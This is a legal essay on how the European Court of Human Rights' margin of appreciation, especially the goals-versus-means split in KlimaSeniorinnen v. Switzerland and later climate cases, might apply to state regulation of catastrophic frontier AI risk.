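# State discretion over goals and means in frontier AI regulation under the European Convention on Human Rights

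## The margin of appreciation and the state's duty to protect life

The European Convention on Human Rights (formally the *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms*, 1950) is a treaty between the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. It requires states to protect life as well as to refrain from killing people, and this duty extends to dangers that private companies create. If the duty covers the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) causes death on a very large scale, each state would have to decide how much risk is tolerable, and then which laws and inspections would keep the risk that low. How much discretion would it have in making those decisions?

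The "margin of appreciation" is the discretion that the European Court of Human Rights leaves to a state in deciding how to comply with the Convention. The Court has no known judgment on catastrophic AI risk. In the closest precedent, the climate case *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court gave states little discretion over climate goals and wide discretion over the means of reaching them. Whether that split could apply to AI depends in part on older rules about when a state must act and how closely the Court reviews what the state did.

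"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Catastrophic AI risk" is the risk that AI causes death or damage on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of human control. Misuse would include a group using a model to help build a biological weapon. Loss of control would mean that an AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop. In either case, a private company will usually have built the model, and companies are not parties to the Convention.

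### The Convention and its court

Under Article 1, states must secure the Convention rights "to everyone within their jurisdiction". Individuals, groups and non-governmental organisations that claim a state has violated their rights can apply to the Court, but only after exhausting domestic remedies. A Chamber of seven judges hears most cases that raise new points, but it can hand a case to the Grand Chamber of seventeen if the case raises a serious question about how to interpret the Convention. A first complaint about catastrophic AI risk would raise such a question, so the Grand Chamber would probably make the law on it.

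Under the principle of subsidiarity, states have the primary responsibility for securing rights, and the Court supervises them. Judges developed this principle and the margin of appreciation over decades of case law. Protocol No. 15, an amending treaty in force since 1 August 2021, added both to the Convention's preamble. The preamble also makes the margin subject to the Court's supervision, so a government cannot end a case simply by invoking the margin.

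On 15 May 2026 the foreign ministers of all 46 Council of Europe member states adopted the Chişinău Declaration by consensus, according to the Council's announcement. Most of it deals with migration, but the full text, reproduced by the immigration-law service EIN in *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation*, also has general passages on subsidiarity. According to these passages, states may reach "a range of different but legitimate solutions" under certain provisions, and where national courts have struck a balance using the Court's criteria, the Court generally requires strong reasons to replace it. The declaration does not bind the Court. It can influence interpretation, but the judges decide how much weight to give it, as the academic blog Strasbourg Observers (2026) points out.

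The deference in that passage applies to balancing that a state has actually done. A government that had never assessed catastrophic AI risk, and whose courts had refused to consider it, would have a weaker claim to deference. This is an inference from the general rule, since the declaration does not address AI safety.

### Positive obligations and harm by private companies

A positive obligation is a duty to act to protect a right. Article 2 is the clearest textual basis for such a duty, because it provides that everyone's right to life "shall be protected by law". Article 8 protects private and family life and the home. Its wording mostly restrains public authorities, but the Court has long derived from it a duty to protect people from serious environmental harm to their health and well-being. Article 8 leaves states more room to weigh other interests, because it lists some, such as public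 safety and economic well-being, that can justify an interference. A state may not suspend Article 2 even in a public emergency, except for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war.

Nobody can sue an AI company at the European Court of Human Rights. *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, a chapter of the Council of Europe's handbook on AI, explains that complaints must be brought against the state for its own failure to prevent or address what the company did, typically a failure to regulate an industry properly. (The ESC is the European Social Charter, a sister treaty on social rights.) The Court's test for dangerous activities under Article 2 covers an activity "whether public or private", so it can apply even if the government neither owns nor runs the laboratory.

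The duty to protect life applies when the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a real risk, in the words of a 2016 recommendation on business and human rights by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers. Under the case law that the Council of Europe cites, a state can breach this duty by failing to take reasonably available measures that had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the damage, even if applicants cannot prove that regulation would have averted the harm.

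In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the European Court of Human Rights collected the duties it had built up in earlier environmental cases:

- The state must have laws geared to the activity and its level of risk, covering licensing, operation, security and supervision, and must enforce them in practice.
- It must investigate in advance, so that it can predict and evaluate harmful effects, though it need not wait for complete data on every aspect before deciding.
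- It must give the public access to the studies that allow people to assess the risk they face.

No court is known to have applied the duty to protect life to frontier AI. Applying it would suggest a need for rules on when a developer may train or release a model, security against theft, supervision by someone able to understand the model, and telling the public what the tests found.

The European Court of Human Rights will not let the duty to protect life impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and it takes account of their priorities and resources. Article 2 applies only if the risk to life is "real and imminent". The Court takes "real" to mean serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, while "imminent" involves closeness in space and time. For climate change, the Court reads this test in light of the grave risk that the damage becomes inevitable and irreversible,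 which helps claims about disasters that unfold slowly or cannot be undone.

This threshold looks like a serious obstacle for an AI complaint. In the climate case, the Court had studies linking heat to past deaths, and Switzerland offered nothing to cast doubt on them. No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, and a government could dispute both its likelihood and its timing. Article 8 may be an easier basis for a complaint, since exposure to a serious environmental risk can sometimes make it applicable before anyone falls ill, but applicants must still show a direct and immediate link to their own private lives. The Court examined the Swiss association's complaint under Article 8 alone and left open whether Article 2 applied.

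### What widens and what narrows the margin

The margin of appreciation determines how strictly the Court reviews a state's choices. In environmental cases the Court asks whether the authorities acted with due diligence and considered all the competing interests, and says it is not its job to determine exactly what the state should have done. When the margin is wide, the Court concentrates on that process and will usually accept a reasoned choice even if the judges would have chosen differently. It examines the choice itself more closely, and expects a stronger justification, when the margin is narrow.

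The Court usually allows more room where European states disagree among themselves. In *Vo v. France* (2004), for example, it let each state decide when the right to life begins, because there was no European consensus. Technical complexity has a similar effect. In environmental policy cases, the judges start by asking whether the decision-making process was adequate, as they did in *Taşkın v. Turkey*, a case about a gold mine. Competing public interests also widen a state's discretion, as in *Hatton v. the United Kingdom* (2003), where the Court weighed the economic value of night flights against the sleep of people living near Heathrow.

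The margin narrows as the threat becomes more serious, a proposition for which the Council of Europe cites *Brincat v. Malta* (2014), about shipyard workers exposed to asbestos. Consensus also narrows it, and in *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court relied on general agreement about what was at stake in climate change. The margin is narrower, too, when the right is more important. The Court gave the state less room in *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), where the criminal law interfered with a gay man's sexual life. And if a few individuals carry a heavy burden for the benefit of everyone else, the state must justify that with detailed and rigorous data.

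For catastrophic AI risk, the extreme gravity of the possible harm and the importance of the right to life favour a narrow margin of appreciation. But the technical subject matter, the large expected benefits and the lack of agreement among states on an acceptable level of risk favour a wide one. The Court has no formula for weighing these factors. Much may depend on what states have to agree about, because they could all accept that the danger is grave and still have no common limit on acceptable risk.

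The standard reason for the Court's deference is that national authorities are better placed than an international court to evaluate "local needs and conditions". This is persuasive for an airport or a gold mine, but less so for an AI model whose failure could kill people in many countries, most of whom have no vote in the state that regulates the developer. A government could fairly answer that its regulators still understand the technology better than judges do, but that supports discretion over technical measures more than discretion over how many deaths to risk.

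### The Council of Europe's handbook on AI

The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and AI* is the fullest official account of how these principles might apply to AI. A drafting group under the Council's Steering Committee for Human Rights prepared it for officials and policymakers between September 2024 and October 2025. Ombudsman Malta reported its publication in April 2026 in *Council of Europe publishes manual on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2026). The handbook starts from the position that the Convention still applies to AI, including in areas that the Council's 2024 treaty on AI does not cover and for states that have not joined it.

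The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a chapter on general principles, repeats the orthodox view of subsidiarity that states have primary responsibility for protecting rights and may enjoy a margin that depends on the circumstances and the right involved. It also cites the Court's remark that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology bears special responsibility for striking the right balance. According to the chapter, the Court can be expected to apply the Convention to AI cases as a "living instrument", interpreted in the light of present-day conditions. States may also have positive obligations to protect people from foreseeable risks, assess how AI systems could affect human rights, and take measures to reduce the risks they find.

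In the passage most relevant to frontier AI, the Council of Europe expects states to have a margin in regulating companies' use of AI, but one that could be "significantly limited" when AI systems present serious risks to human rights. An applicant would certainly quote this passage, which supports a narrower margin in general terms but doesn't distinguish between the level of protection a state aims for and the measures it chooses. Elsewhere in the chapter, the drafters go further and write that states are obliged to protect people through "mandatory human rights due diligence obligations". They cite no judgment for this, and it is in tension with the Court's usual practice of leaving the choice of means to states.

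The handbook does not predict the outcome of future cases, and it focuses on AI in public governance. It offers a ministry plenty of guidance on whether to use an algorithm, but only general principles on whether to let a company release a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

### AI cases before the Court

The Court's preparation for AI has also centred on other harms. Its Registry, the staff who support the judges, wrote the European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) as a background paper for a judicial seminar. The paper covers freedom of expression, fair trials and discrimination. The Registry described the law on AI as still at an initial stage and said it was not trying to prejudge future cases. Arnfinn Bårdsen, a judge of the Court, observed in Verfassungsblog's *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human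 Rights* (2025) that none of the Court's key judgments on digital technology concerned AI as such. He listed dangers including lost privacy, manipulated elections and the blurring of truth and untruth. He did not mention mass death, although he said the list could be virtually endless.

No case on catastrophic AI risk is known to be pending before the European Court of Human Rights as of early December 2026. The Court's *Cases pending before the Grand Chamber* includes no known AI case. A judge spoke in Warsaw in October 2026 on the Court's role in the age of AI, and the Court's notice of the event, *Court representatives participate in the 17th Warsaw Human Rights Seminar* (2026), mentions no such case either. This is fairly weak evidence, because the Court had 59,800 applications pending on 31 October, about 7,300 of them before a Chamber or the Grand Chamber (European Court of Human Rights,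 2026), and a complaint about AI could be among them without having attracted attention.

Bårdsen expects the Court to move case by case, after states have acted, and to take account of any consensus emerging in national law, in the European Union and in international law. Such a consensus would narrow governments' discretion over AI, but it has to come largely from governments themselves. This gives them an incentive not to agree, because until they do, each can argue that it may choose its own level of risk.

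## KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland: little discretion over goals, much over means

The Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is a Swiss association that promotes climate protection on behalf of its members, more than 2,000 women whose average age is 73. Its lawsuit relied on evidence that heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women. Together with four individual women, the association argued that Switzerland was doing too little to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. The Swiss courts never examined that claim, so the association and the four women took it to the European Court of Human Rights.

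In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found on 9 April 2024, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8. It also found unanimously that the Swiss courts had denied the association access to a court. The four women's own complaints failed because they did not meet the Court's strict test for individual victims, but the association could act for its members.

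The Court thought it "more questionable" whether the Swiss shortcomings threatened life seriously enough to bring in Article 2, and it did not decide the point. It still drew on Article 2 case law because the principles under Articles 2 and 8 are largely the same, and it called those principles a useful basis for climate cases under both. A lawyer applying the distinction between goals and means in an Article 2 complaint would therefore have some support in the judgment's text, but no ruling that the distinction applies there.

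### Why the Court divided the margin

Before KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court had long given states a wide margin of appreciation in environmental cases, particularly over the substance of a policy, and had left the choice of means to them. Under that case law, a government that fails to apply one measure in its own legislation can still meet its positive obligation in another way. On this approach, the Court might have accepted a weak emissions target as a policy choice.

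The Court decided that it could not apply these rules unchanged, because its earlier cases had concerned isolated sources of environmental harm. In paragraph 542 it held that climate protection should carry "considerable weight" against any competing considerations. In paragraph 543 it concluded that states have a reduced margin over their commitment to combating climate change and over the aims they set, and a wide margin over the means of achieving those aims. It relied on these reasons:

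- Scientific evidence of how climate change affects Convention rights. Much of it came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.
- The urgency of acting, which the Court also treated as a matter of scientific evidence.
- The severity of the consequences.
- Irreversibility, meaning the grave risk that the damage reaches a point where nobody can undo it.
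- A recognised link to human rights. Scientists, political bodies and courts had all accepted that climate change affects the enjoyment of rights.
- Global effects. Greenhouse gases do harm everywhere, unlike pollution that stays within one state's borders.
- States' poor record. Governments had generally done too little over several decades, and the IPCC had warned of "a rapidly closing window of opportunity".
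- Consensus and accepted commitments. States generally agreed on what was at stake in reducing overall emissions, and they had accepted commitments to achieve carbon neutrality.

Everything on this list except consensus and accepted commitments comes from paragraph 542, where the Court explained why climate protection weighs so heavily. It added those two in paragraph 543, alongside the nature and gravity of the threat, where it reduced the margin. It did not rank the reasons or say whether any was unnecessary.

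An applicant could point to the severity, irreversibility and cross-border effects of catastrophic AI risk, and argue that the same features made the climate case special. A government could answer that the Court reduced the margin for a goal that states had already accepted, and that they have accepted no comparable goal for catastrophic AI risk. Both readings fit the text, but the government's fits paragraph 543 somewhat better, because the Court described the goal there by reference to the states' own commitments.

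The scientific evidence was strong, but the Court did not insist on certainty. It cited the IPCC's finding, made with only "medium confidence", that climate change increases deaths from heat. It also cited studies attributing tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000 to heatwaves. So the uncertainty was about how much climate change had added to a kind of death that doctors already observe, whereas no one has yet observed an AI catastrophe.

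The wide margin over means covers operational choices and policies, which a state may adapt to its priorities and resources. The Court described them as ways to meet "internationally anchored targets and commitments", so even this wide margin presupposes that there is a target to meet.

### Three layers of climate goal

The Court considered goals at three levels of detail and treated them differently, so it matters which goal the reduced margin covers.

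The most general goal is to prevent harm. Under paragraph 546, states must adopt regulations and measures aimed at keeping greenhouse gas concentrations and global temperature below levels capable of causing serious and irreversible harm to human rights. The Court based this requirement on the climate treaties and the IPCC's evidence. The requirement contains no numerical limit, and a court could in principle set a similar one for another danger on which governments had never negotiated a limit.

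The international aims are more specific. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, states agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The Court held in paragraph 547 that these aims must inform national policy, but that they "cannot of themselves suffice" as a test of whether one state has complied with the Convention. A global temperature limit does not determine how much Switzerland may emit. Each state has to define its own path to carbon neutrality, depending on the sources and levels of its emissions.

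What the Court actually reviews is the state's own path. Every state must reduce its emissions substantially and progressively, with a view to net neutrality "within, in principle, the next three decades". (A country is at net neutrality when it adds no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than it removes.) It must start immediately and set intermediate goals, so that it does not leave a disproportionate burden to future generations, and it should put the targets into binding national law. Under paragraph 550, the Court then asks whether the authorities have had due regard to the need to:

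- set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions remaining until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
- set interim targets and pathways that can, in principle, meet the overall national goal;
- provide evidence of whether they are meeting the targets;
- keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
- act in good time, and in an appropriate and consistent manner, when they devise and implement legislation.

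The Court makes an overall assessment, so falling short on one item does not necessarily put a state outside its margin. The phrase "due regard" also gives states some leeway. But the list is far more detailed than a general duty to have a climate policy, and the Court did not sort the items into goals and means. Setting a date for neutrality clearly concerns goals. Acting in good time concerns both, since a government can be late in adopting a target or late in acting on it.

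States have a wide margin over means, but the Court said expressly that procedural safeguards matter for the choice of means as well. Authorities must give the public access to the relevant studies, as in other environmental cases, and must have some procedure for taking its views into account, especially those of the people at risk. States must also adapt to the warming they fail to prevent, but the Court did not need to examine Switzerland's adaptation measures because its failure on emissions was enough for a violation.

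A very general goal for frontier AI, such as a duty to prevent AI from causing mass death, would be easy to write, and few governments would object to it. A more specific goal would be harder to set, because there is no international figure from which a state could work out what it has to do at home. *KlimaSeniorinnen* does not show how a court could get from the general harm to a national path without international aims in between.

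### The distinction applied to Switzerland

The Court judged Swiss law as it stood on 14 February 2024, the day it adopted the judgment. It went through the law period by period:

| Period | Swiss law | Problem identified by the Court |
|---|---|---|
| To 2020 | Emissions 20% below the 1990 level by 2020 | Target too low for the long-term objective, and missed: the average reduction for 2013–2020 was about 11% |
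| 2021–2024 | A further reduction of 1.5% a year | Enacted only in December 2021, after a gap |
| 2025–2030 | No target in law | Unregulated |
| 2031–2050 | Interim targets, including 75% below 1990 by 2040, and net zero by 2050 | Concrete measures still to come, and the statute not yet in force |

The finding that the 2020 target was too low came from the Swiss government, not from the judges' own view of climate science. In 2009 the government had concluded that industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 to limit warming to between 2 and 2.4°C. The Swiss target was below that range, even though the range was meant for a weaker limit than 1.5°C.

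The Court's treatment of the 2021 referendum shows the distinction most clearly. In 2017 the government proposed a law to reduce emissions by 50% by 2030, with 30% to be cut within Switzerland and the rest through measures abroad. Parliament adopted a revised law, but voters rejected it in June 2021. The government told the Court that the voters had objected to the proposed means but still accepted the need to combat global warming. The Court replied that states have a wide margin over means, and it did not criticise the voters for rejecting this particular law. But the vote had left Switzerland with no rules for the period after 2020, and the stopgap law that followed ended in 2024. The Court treated these gaps as a failure to set the necessary objectives and goals, regardless of how a country organises its legislative process.

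Switzerland could therefore reject any given climate law but could not go without a target. This distinction is workable, although it depends on accepting the government's account of why people voted as they did. The Court accepted that the dispute was about means. If a referendum had rejected the target itself, the Court would have faced a direct conflict between a popular vote and the reduced margin.

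By the time of the judgment, Switzerland also had a Climate Act, which voters had approved in June 2023. The Court acknowledged that the Act promised significant progress. However, the Act contained general targets and left the government to propose concrete measures "in good time", and its interim targets began only in 2031. Given the urgency, the Court had difficulty accepting that a promise of later measures was enough. The defect was partly a lack of means, since a state has a wide choice of measures but must adopt some.

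The remaining issue was the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that a country may still emit if the world is to have a given chance of staying within a temperature limit. Switzerland had not calculated one. Relying on a 2012 policy paper, the government argued that there was no established method for calculating a single country's budget, and that its national policy took a similar approach anyway.

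Assuming equal emissions per person from 2020 onwards, the association itself calculated that Switzerland had a remaining carbon budget of 0.44 billion tonnes for a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, or 0.33 billion tonnes for an 83% chance. If the country cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 34% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, it would exhaust the larger budget by around 2034 and the smaller one by 2030. On these figures, Switzerland was allowing itself more than an equal share per person.

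The Court set out this estimate but did not order Switzerland to adopt it, and it declined to settle the parties' dispute about several other studies. It was not convinced that an effective regulatory framework was possible without quantifying national emission limits "through a carbon budget or otherwise", and Switzerland had no domestic measure that attempted this. The Court answered the argument about method by noting that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already rejected a similar one and that European Union climate law provides for indicative budgets.

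Any government defending its record on catastrophic AI risk would probably make the same argument, since no established method exists for calculating that risk either. The Swiss case suggests that a state must at least try to quantify. But it is only a partial precedent, because nobody has an AI equivalent of the global carbon budget, which the IPCC had already estimated. The disagreement in the Swiss case was about how to divide that budget among countries.

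The Court concluded that Switzerland had "exceeded its margin of appreciation", without specifying whether it meant the reduced margin over goals or the wide one over means. A commentary on Verfassungsblog attributes the violation to failures both to set binding targets and to adopt sufficient measures. The Registry's summary at the head of the judgment, which does not bind the Court, describes the margin Switzerland exceeded as wide. If that summary is right, Switzerland might have lost even without the reduced margin, because it had left years unregulated and missed its own target. That possibility makes the judgment somewhat weaker evidence of how strictly the Court will review a goal that a government has properly set.

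### What Switzerland has to do now

The Court did not tell Switzerland which measures to take. It explained that the issues were complex and that states have more discretion over means than over goals, so Switzerland was better placed than the Court to choose. Switzerland would do so with help from the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that supervises whether states carry out judgments.

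The argument has since moved to means. *Klima-Urteil* (2026), a press release that Greenpeace Schweiz and the association issued jointly in October, gives the applicants' account. In 2025 the Committee invited Switzerland to consider creating an independent climate council to monitor and evaluate its policy. Switzerland refused, but offered regular exchanges between ministers and ProClim, a scientific network, and said it would consider making the rules on internal monitoring more precise for the period after 2030. Cordelia Bähr, the association's lead lawyer, objected that a council's job is to review policy independently and continuously, not just to supply knowledge. The Committee was due to consider the matter in December 2026.

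Under the judgment, Switzerland can probably refuse to set up a council, because the design of an institution is a choice of means. It would still have to show in some other way whether it is meeting its targets, and Bähr may be right that scientists talking to ministers will not show this.

### Judge Eicke's objection and the replies to it

Strasbourg Observers described the recognition of positive obligations on climate change as probably the judgment's most impactful and controversial shift. Judge Tim Eicke cast the only vote against finding a violation of Article 8, and his separate opinion is the fullest statement of the case against the reduced margin. He wrote that every tenth of a degree of warming adds to the damage, and that he disagreed only about the Court's role.

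Eicke regarded the reduced margin as a clear break with the Court's approach to difficult social and technical questions. The Court had developed that approach, which gave states a wide margin, in cases much less complex than climate change, such as those on aircraft noise. This implies that if complexity called for restraint over flights at Heathrow, it should call for more restraint over a whole country's energy and transport policy. The majority justified the reduced margin by citing the gravity of the threat, the general consensus on the stakes and the states' commitments to carbon neutrality. Eicke called this "wholly inadequate" to explain such a different approach.

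Eicke also argued that states had agreed on a temperature goal but had purposely avoided agreeing on what each of them owed. Under the older Kyoto Protocol, some states had accepted binding and specific reductions. The Paris Agreement replaced this approach with a voluntary system in which each state determines its own contribution in light of its circumstances and capabilities. He found this hard to reconcile with the Court's task of enforcing one minimum standard for everybody.

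Eicke also thought the Court ill-equipped to judge whether a state keeps its targets in line with the best available evidence. Switzerland's 2022 report to the UN climate bodies ran to 297 pages, and the team that had reviewed its previous submissions had 21 experts covering six specialist areas. The Court has no similar team. He also urged great care over the referendum, so that the Court did not appear to treat a democratic vote as part of the violation. He thought the majority had "tried to run before it could walk", and he would have limited the case to access to a court and, "at a push", procedural duties such as access to information.

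The legal scholar Christina Eckes defends the judgment in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, where she argues that the reduced margin and the duty to quantify a state's fair share strengthened participation and deliberation within national democracies. She cites the Court's remark that democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority of voters and representatives, in disregard of the rule of law. Her argument responds to the worry about the referendum but has less bearing on whether consensus is a good enough reason to depart from earlier cases.

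Darian Pavli, a judge of the Court, comes closer to that point in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026). He notes that three other international courts, including the International Court of Justice, have since given advisory opinions on climate change, and that their overall approaches to state obligations largely converge with Strasbourg's. This makes the judgment look less isolated than it did in April 2024. But later agreement among courts cannot show that there was sufficient agreement among governments when the judgment was given.

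The facts of the case may supply a better answer. In December 2021 Switzerland told the United Nations that it would cut emissions by at least 50% by 2030 and was committed to limiting warming to 1.5°C. But it had no law covering the years from 2025 to 2030. Holding a government to a goal it has announced is much less intrusive than choosing one for it, and the majority left Switzerland to define its own path. This answer would not work against a state that had never announced a goal for AI risk, so Eicke's objection would have more force there than in the climate case.

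### Whether a carbon budget is a goal or a means

The duty to quantify emissions has also drawn criticism. A government can control emissions through yearly percentage targets, limits for each sector or a tax, and a national carbon budget looks like one accounting technique among several. If the state may choose the technique, the Court seems to have presented a review of means as a review of goals when it faulted Switzerland for having no budget.

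The Court's wording lends this some support. In paragraph 572 it acknowledged that the "measures and methods" determining the details of climate policy fall within the wide margin, and in the same sentence it faulted Switzerland for never trying to quantify its remaining carbon budget. The title of Chris Hilson's chapter in Boennemann and Tigre's *Transformation of European Climate Litigation* places the carbon budget "within a Wide Margin of Appreciation". The list in paragraph 550 does allow "another equivalent method of quantification", but it is unclear how much freedom that gives, since the Court was not persuaded by Switzerland's claim to be doing something similar to budgeting.

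Pavli defends the requirement as simple arithmetic. Humanity has a limited carbon budget for staying within the agreed temperature limits, and the numbers will not add up unless someone converts the global figure into national or regional ones. Bähr, in an article that KlimaSeniorinnen (2025) published in an unofficial translation, treats quantification as a human rights obligation that follows from Article 8 itself.

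Pavli's defence is persuasive but incomplete. A national budget limits how much a country may emit and leaves open whether the reductions come from cars, heating or cement, so it resembles a goal more than a policy. But setting national budgets requires dividing the global total among countries, and how to do that fairly is contested. One approach gives each person an equal share, while another gives smaller shares to countries that are wealthier or have emitted more in the past. The Court referred to equity and to each state's capabilities but adopted no formula. According to Pavli, national courts are already dealing with questions about a country's fair share and how to calculate it, but these questions have yet to reach Strasbourg.

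The Court found Switzerland in breach because its regulatory framework had gaps, it had missed its targets and it had no carbon budget. The Court has not decided how lenient a quantified national goal can be, and it has not yet rejected a complete one as too weak. In practice, the reduced margin of appreciation has mostly required states to set a quantified goal and be able to justify it. A first judgment on AI risk, if one ever came, would more plausibly impose a similar duty than dictate an acceptable level of risk, though this is an inference from a single case.

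### Norway and Austria: the judgment in later cases

The European Court of Human Rights issued five climate rulings in 2025 and declared four of the applications inadmissible, according to Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026). The exception was *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, which a Chamber decided on 28 October. Two environmental organisations and six individuals challenged Norway's 2016 decision to grant ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. They complained that Norway had not first properly assessed the climate effects, including emissions from burning exported oil and gas.

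The Chamber treated the case as one about procedure. It held that before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity of this kind, it must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive environmental impact assessment, in good faith and using the best available science. The Chamber relied partly on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. For petroleum projects, the assessment must at least quantify the expected emissions, at home and abroad. The authorities must also check whether the project is compatible with their duties under national and international climate law, and consult an informed public while all options are still open.

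Norway had not done all of this before granting the licences, and the Chamber agreed with the applicants that the process was "not fully comprehensive". But it found no violation, because companies needed a later approval before they could extract oil, and Norway could complete the assessment at that stage. The Chamber relied on the Norwegian Supreme Court's statement that the authorities must refuse approval if climate considerations require it, on a ruling of the EFTA Court (which interprets European Economic Area law for Norway), and on an official assurance that future approvals would cover emissions from combustion. It warned that widespread waivers of the assessment could completely undermine its purpose, and noted that Norway had apparently approved several projects without one.

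The case shows what the Court can still review when states have a wide margin over means. Norway could choose when to carry out the assessment, but the Chamber specified its required contents in some detail. This would help an applicant in an AI case, because a duty to study a dangerous activity before authorising it does not depend on an agreed limit. However, the check against existing legal duties requires that such duties exist, and the Chamber was writing only about climate change.

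*Greenpeace Nordic* adds little on goals. Nobody disputed that Norway had joined the international climate framework and set objectives in national law. In its reasoning on the merits, the Chamber repeated that climate protection carries considerable weight and that states have a wide margin over means. It did not repeat that they have a reduced margin over goals, probably because no issue in the case depended on it.

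Six weeks later, the European Court of Human Rights' *Peter Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025) showed that the Court had kept the reduced margin. A different Chamber restated that states have little discretion over goals and much over means, then unanimously declared the application inadmissible. Three individuals and the environmental organisation Global 2000 had asked Austria's minister for economic affairs to ban the sale of fossil fuels in stages, from 2025 for solid fuels and from 2040 for aviation fuel, or to take other equally effective measures. The minister replied that trade law gave her no power to do so, and the Austrian courts agreed.

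Because states have a wide margin over means, the Court held that Article 8 gives nobody a right to a particular mitigation measure, from a particular authority, under a law of the applicant's choosing. The three individuals' claims failed for a separate reason, because they had not shown that climate change affected them personally with the necessary severity.

Global 2000 also had evidence to support an argument about goals. European Union law required Austria to cut certain emissions by 48% between 2005 and 2030, and Austria's Environment Agency had concluded in 2023 that existing measures would achieve only 27%. The Chamber accepted that the agency had predicted a shortfall but held that referring to its report was not enough on its own. Global 2000 had not explained how Austria's framework of objectives was deficient or why the country's existing regulation was inadequate, and it had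 not said that it had tried other remedies in Austria or that none existed.

This is a demanding standard of proof, given that a government-owned expert body had forecast that Austria would miss its target by a wide margin. It may reflect the applicants' framing, since they had asked a single minister for a single ban. The Verfassungsblog commentary *High Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) concludes that the Court neither demanded more than in earlier cases nor retreated from *KlimaSeniorinnen*. A complaint asking Strasbourg for a specific AI measure, such as a ban on training a certain kind of model, would therefore probably fail even if the underlying worry were justified.

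Pavli explains the Austrian decision in the same way on Verfassungsblog. He writes that the Court is mainly concerned with a state's overall progress and leaves it considerable freedom over the combination of sacrifices and measures, but he considers the endpoint much firmer. Other international courts have tended to define climate duties as duties of conduct, which require states to make a diligent effort. Pavli considers the duty to bring net national emissions to zero by about 2050 closer to an obligation of outcome, although the words "in principle" may allow less economically developed states some extra time.

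His assessment also shows that the Court has barely tested the reduced margin. As of June 2026 it had not ruled again on the merits of a country's overall climate obligations, so *KlimaSeniorinnen* remained the only case in which it had applied the reduced margin and found a violation. Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026) describes the then-pending *Müllner* as possibly the next major test. Observers expect it to clarify mainly how the case law applies to individuals who allege concrete harm from climate change, so the ruling may do little to settle how ambitious a state's goal has to be.

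## The 1.5°C limit: how climate law acquired a shared goal

When the European Court of Human Rights decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it could refer to a temperature limit that almost every government had accepted. Governments had promised in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" climate change without defining the danger, and they did not write 1.5°C into a treaty until 2015. On catastrophic AI risk, they are closer to 1992 than to 2015. It therefore matters for AI regulation what courts were able to do between those years, and why the 1.5°C figure was useful to judges.

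### From "dangerous" interference to 2°C

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change has 198 parties. It does not specify a safe concentration of greenhouse gases or a way to assess what counts as dangerous, as Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues point out in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2015).

The first figure to fill this gap was 2°C. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces it to a passing suggestion in papers that the economist William Nordhaus wrote in 1975 and 1977. Nordhaus reasoned that warming of 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. He cited no data for this and called his way of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory". By 2010 he had forgotten making the suggestion.

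In 1995 the German government's Advisory Council on Global Change calculated a warming limit of 2°C above pre-industrial levels. It put the highest average global temperature of roughly the last 800,000 years at 16.1°C and added half a degree of tolerance, which gave a ceiling of 16.6°C. The global average was then 15.3°C, which left 1.3°C of further warming. Adding the roughly 0.7°C of warming that had already occurred since pre-industrial times gave 2°C. The half degree of tolerance was a judgment, and a full degree would have given a limit of 2.5°C.

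Jaeger and Jaeger credit the council with persuading Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister. European Union environment ministers adopted the limit at their meeting of 25–26 June 1996. According to DeSmog (2022), they paired it with a ceiling of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, about twice the pre-industrial level. Knutti and colleagues cite a range in which doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, so a government could have respected the ceiling and still missed the temperature limit.

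### From 2°C to 1.5°C

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, retraced the later steps in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, which the United Nations has published. The wording became more precise and its legal status generally stronger:

| Year | Text | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Climate convention | Prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" | Binding treaty without a figure |
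| 1996 | EU environment ministers | Temperatures "should not exceed 2 degrees above pre-industrial level" | EU policy |
| 2009 | Copenhagen Accord | "the increase in global temperature should be below 2°C" | Not binding; the parties only took note of it |
| 2010 | Cancún Agreements | "hold the increase in global average temperature below 2°C" | Decision of the parties |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | "well below 2°C", and "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C | Binding treaty |
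| 2021 | Glasgow Climate Pact | Parties resolve "to pursue efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C" | Decision of the parties |
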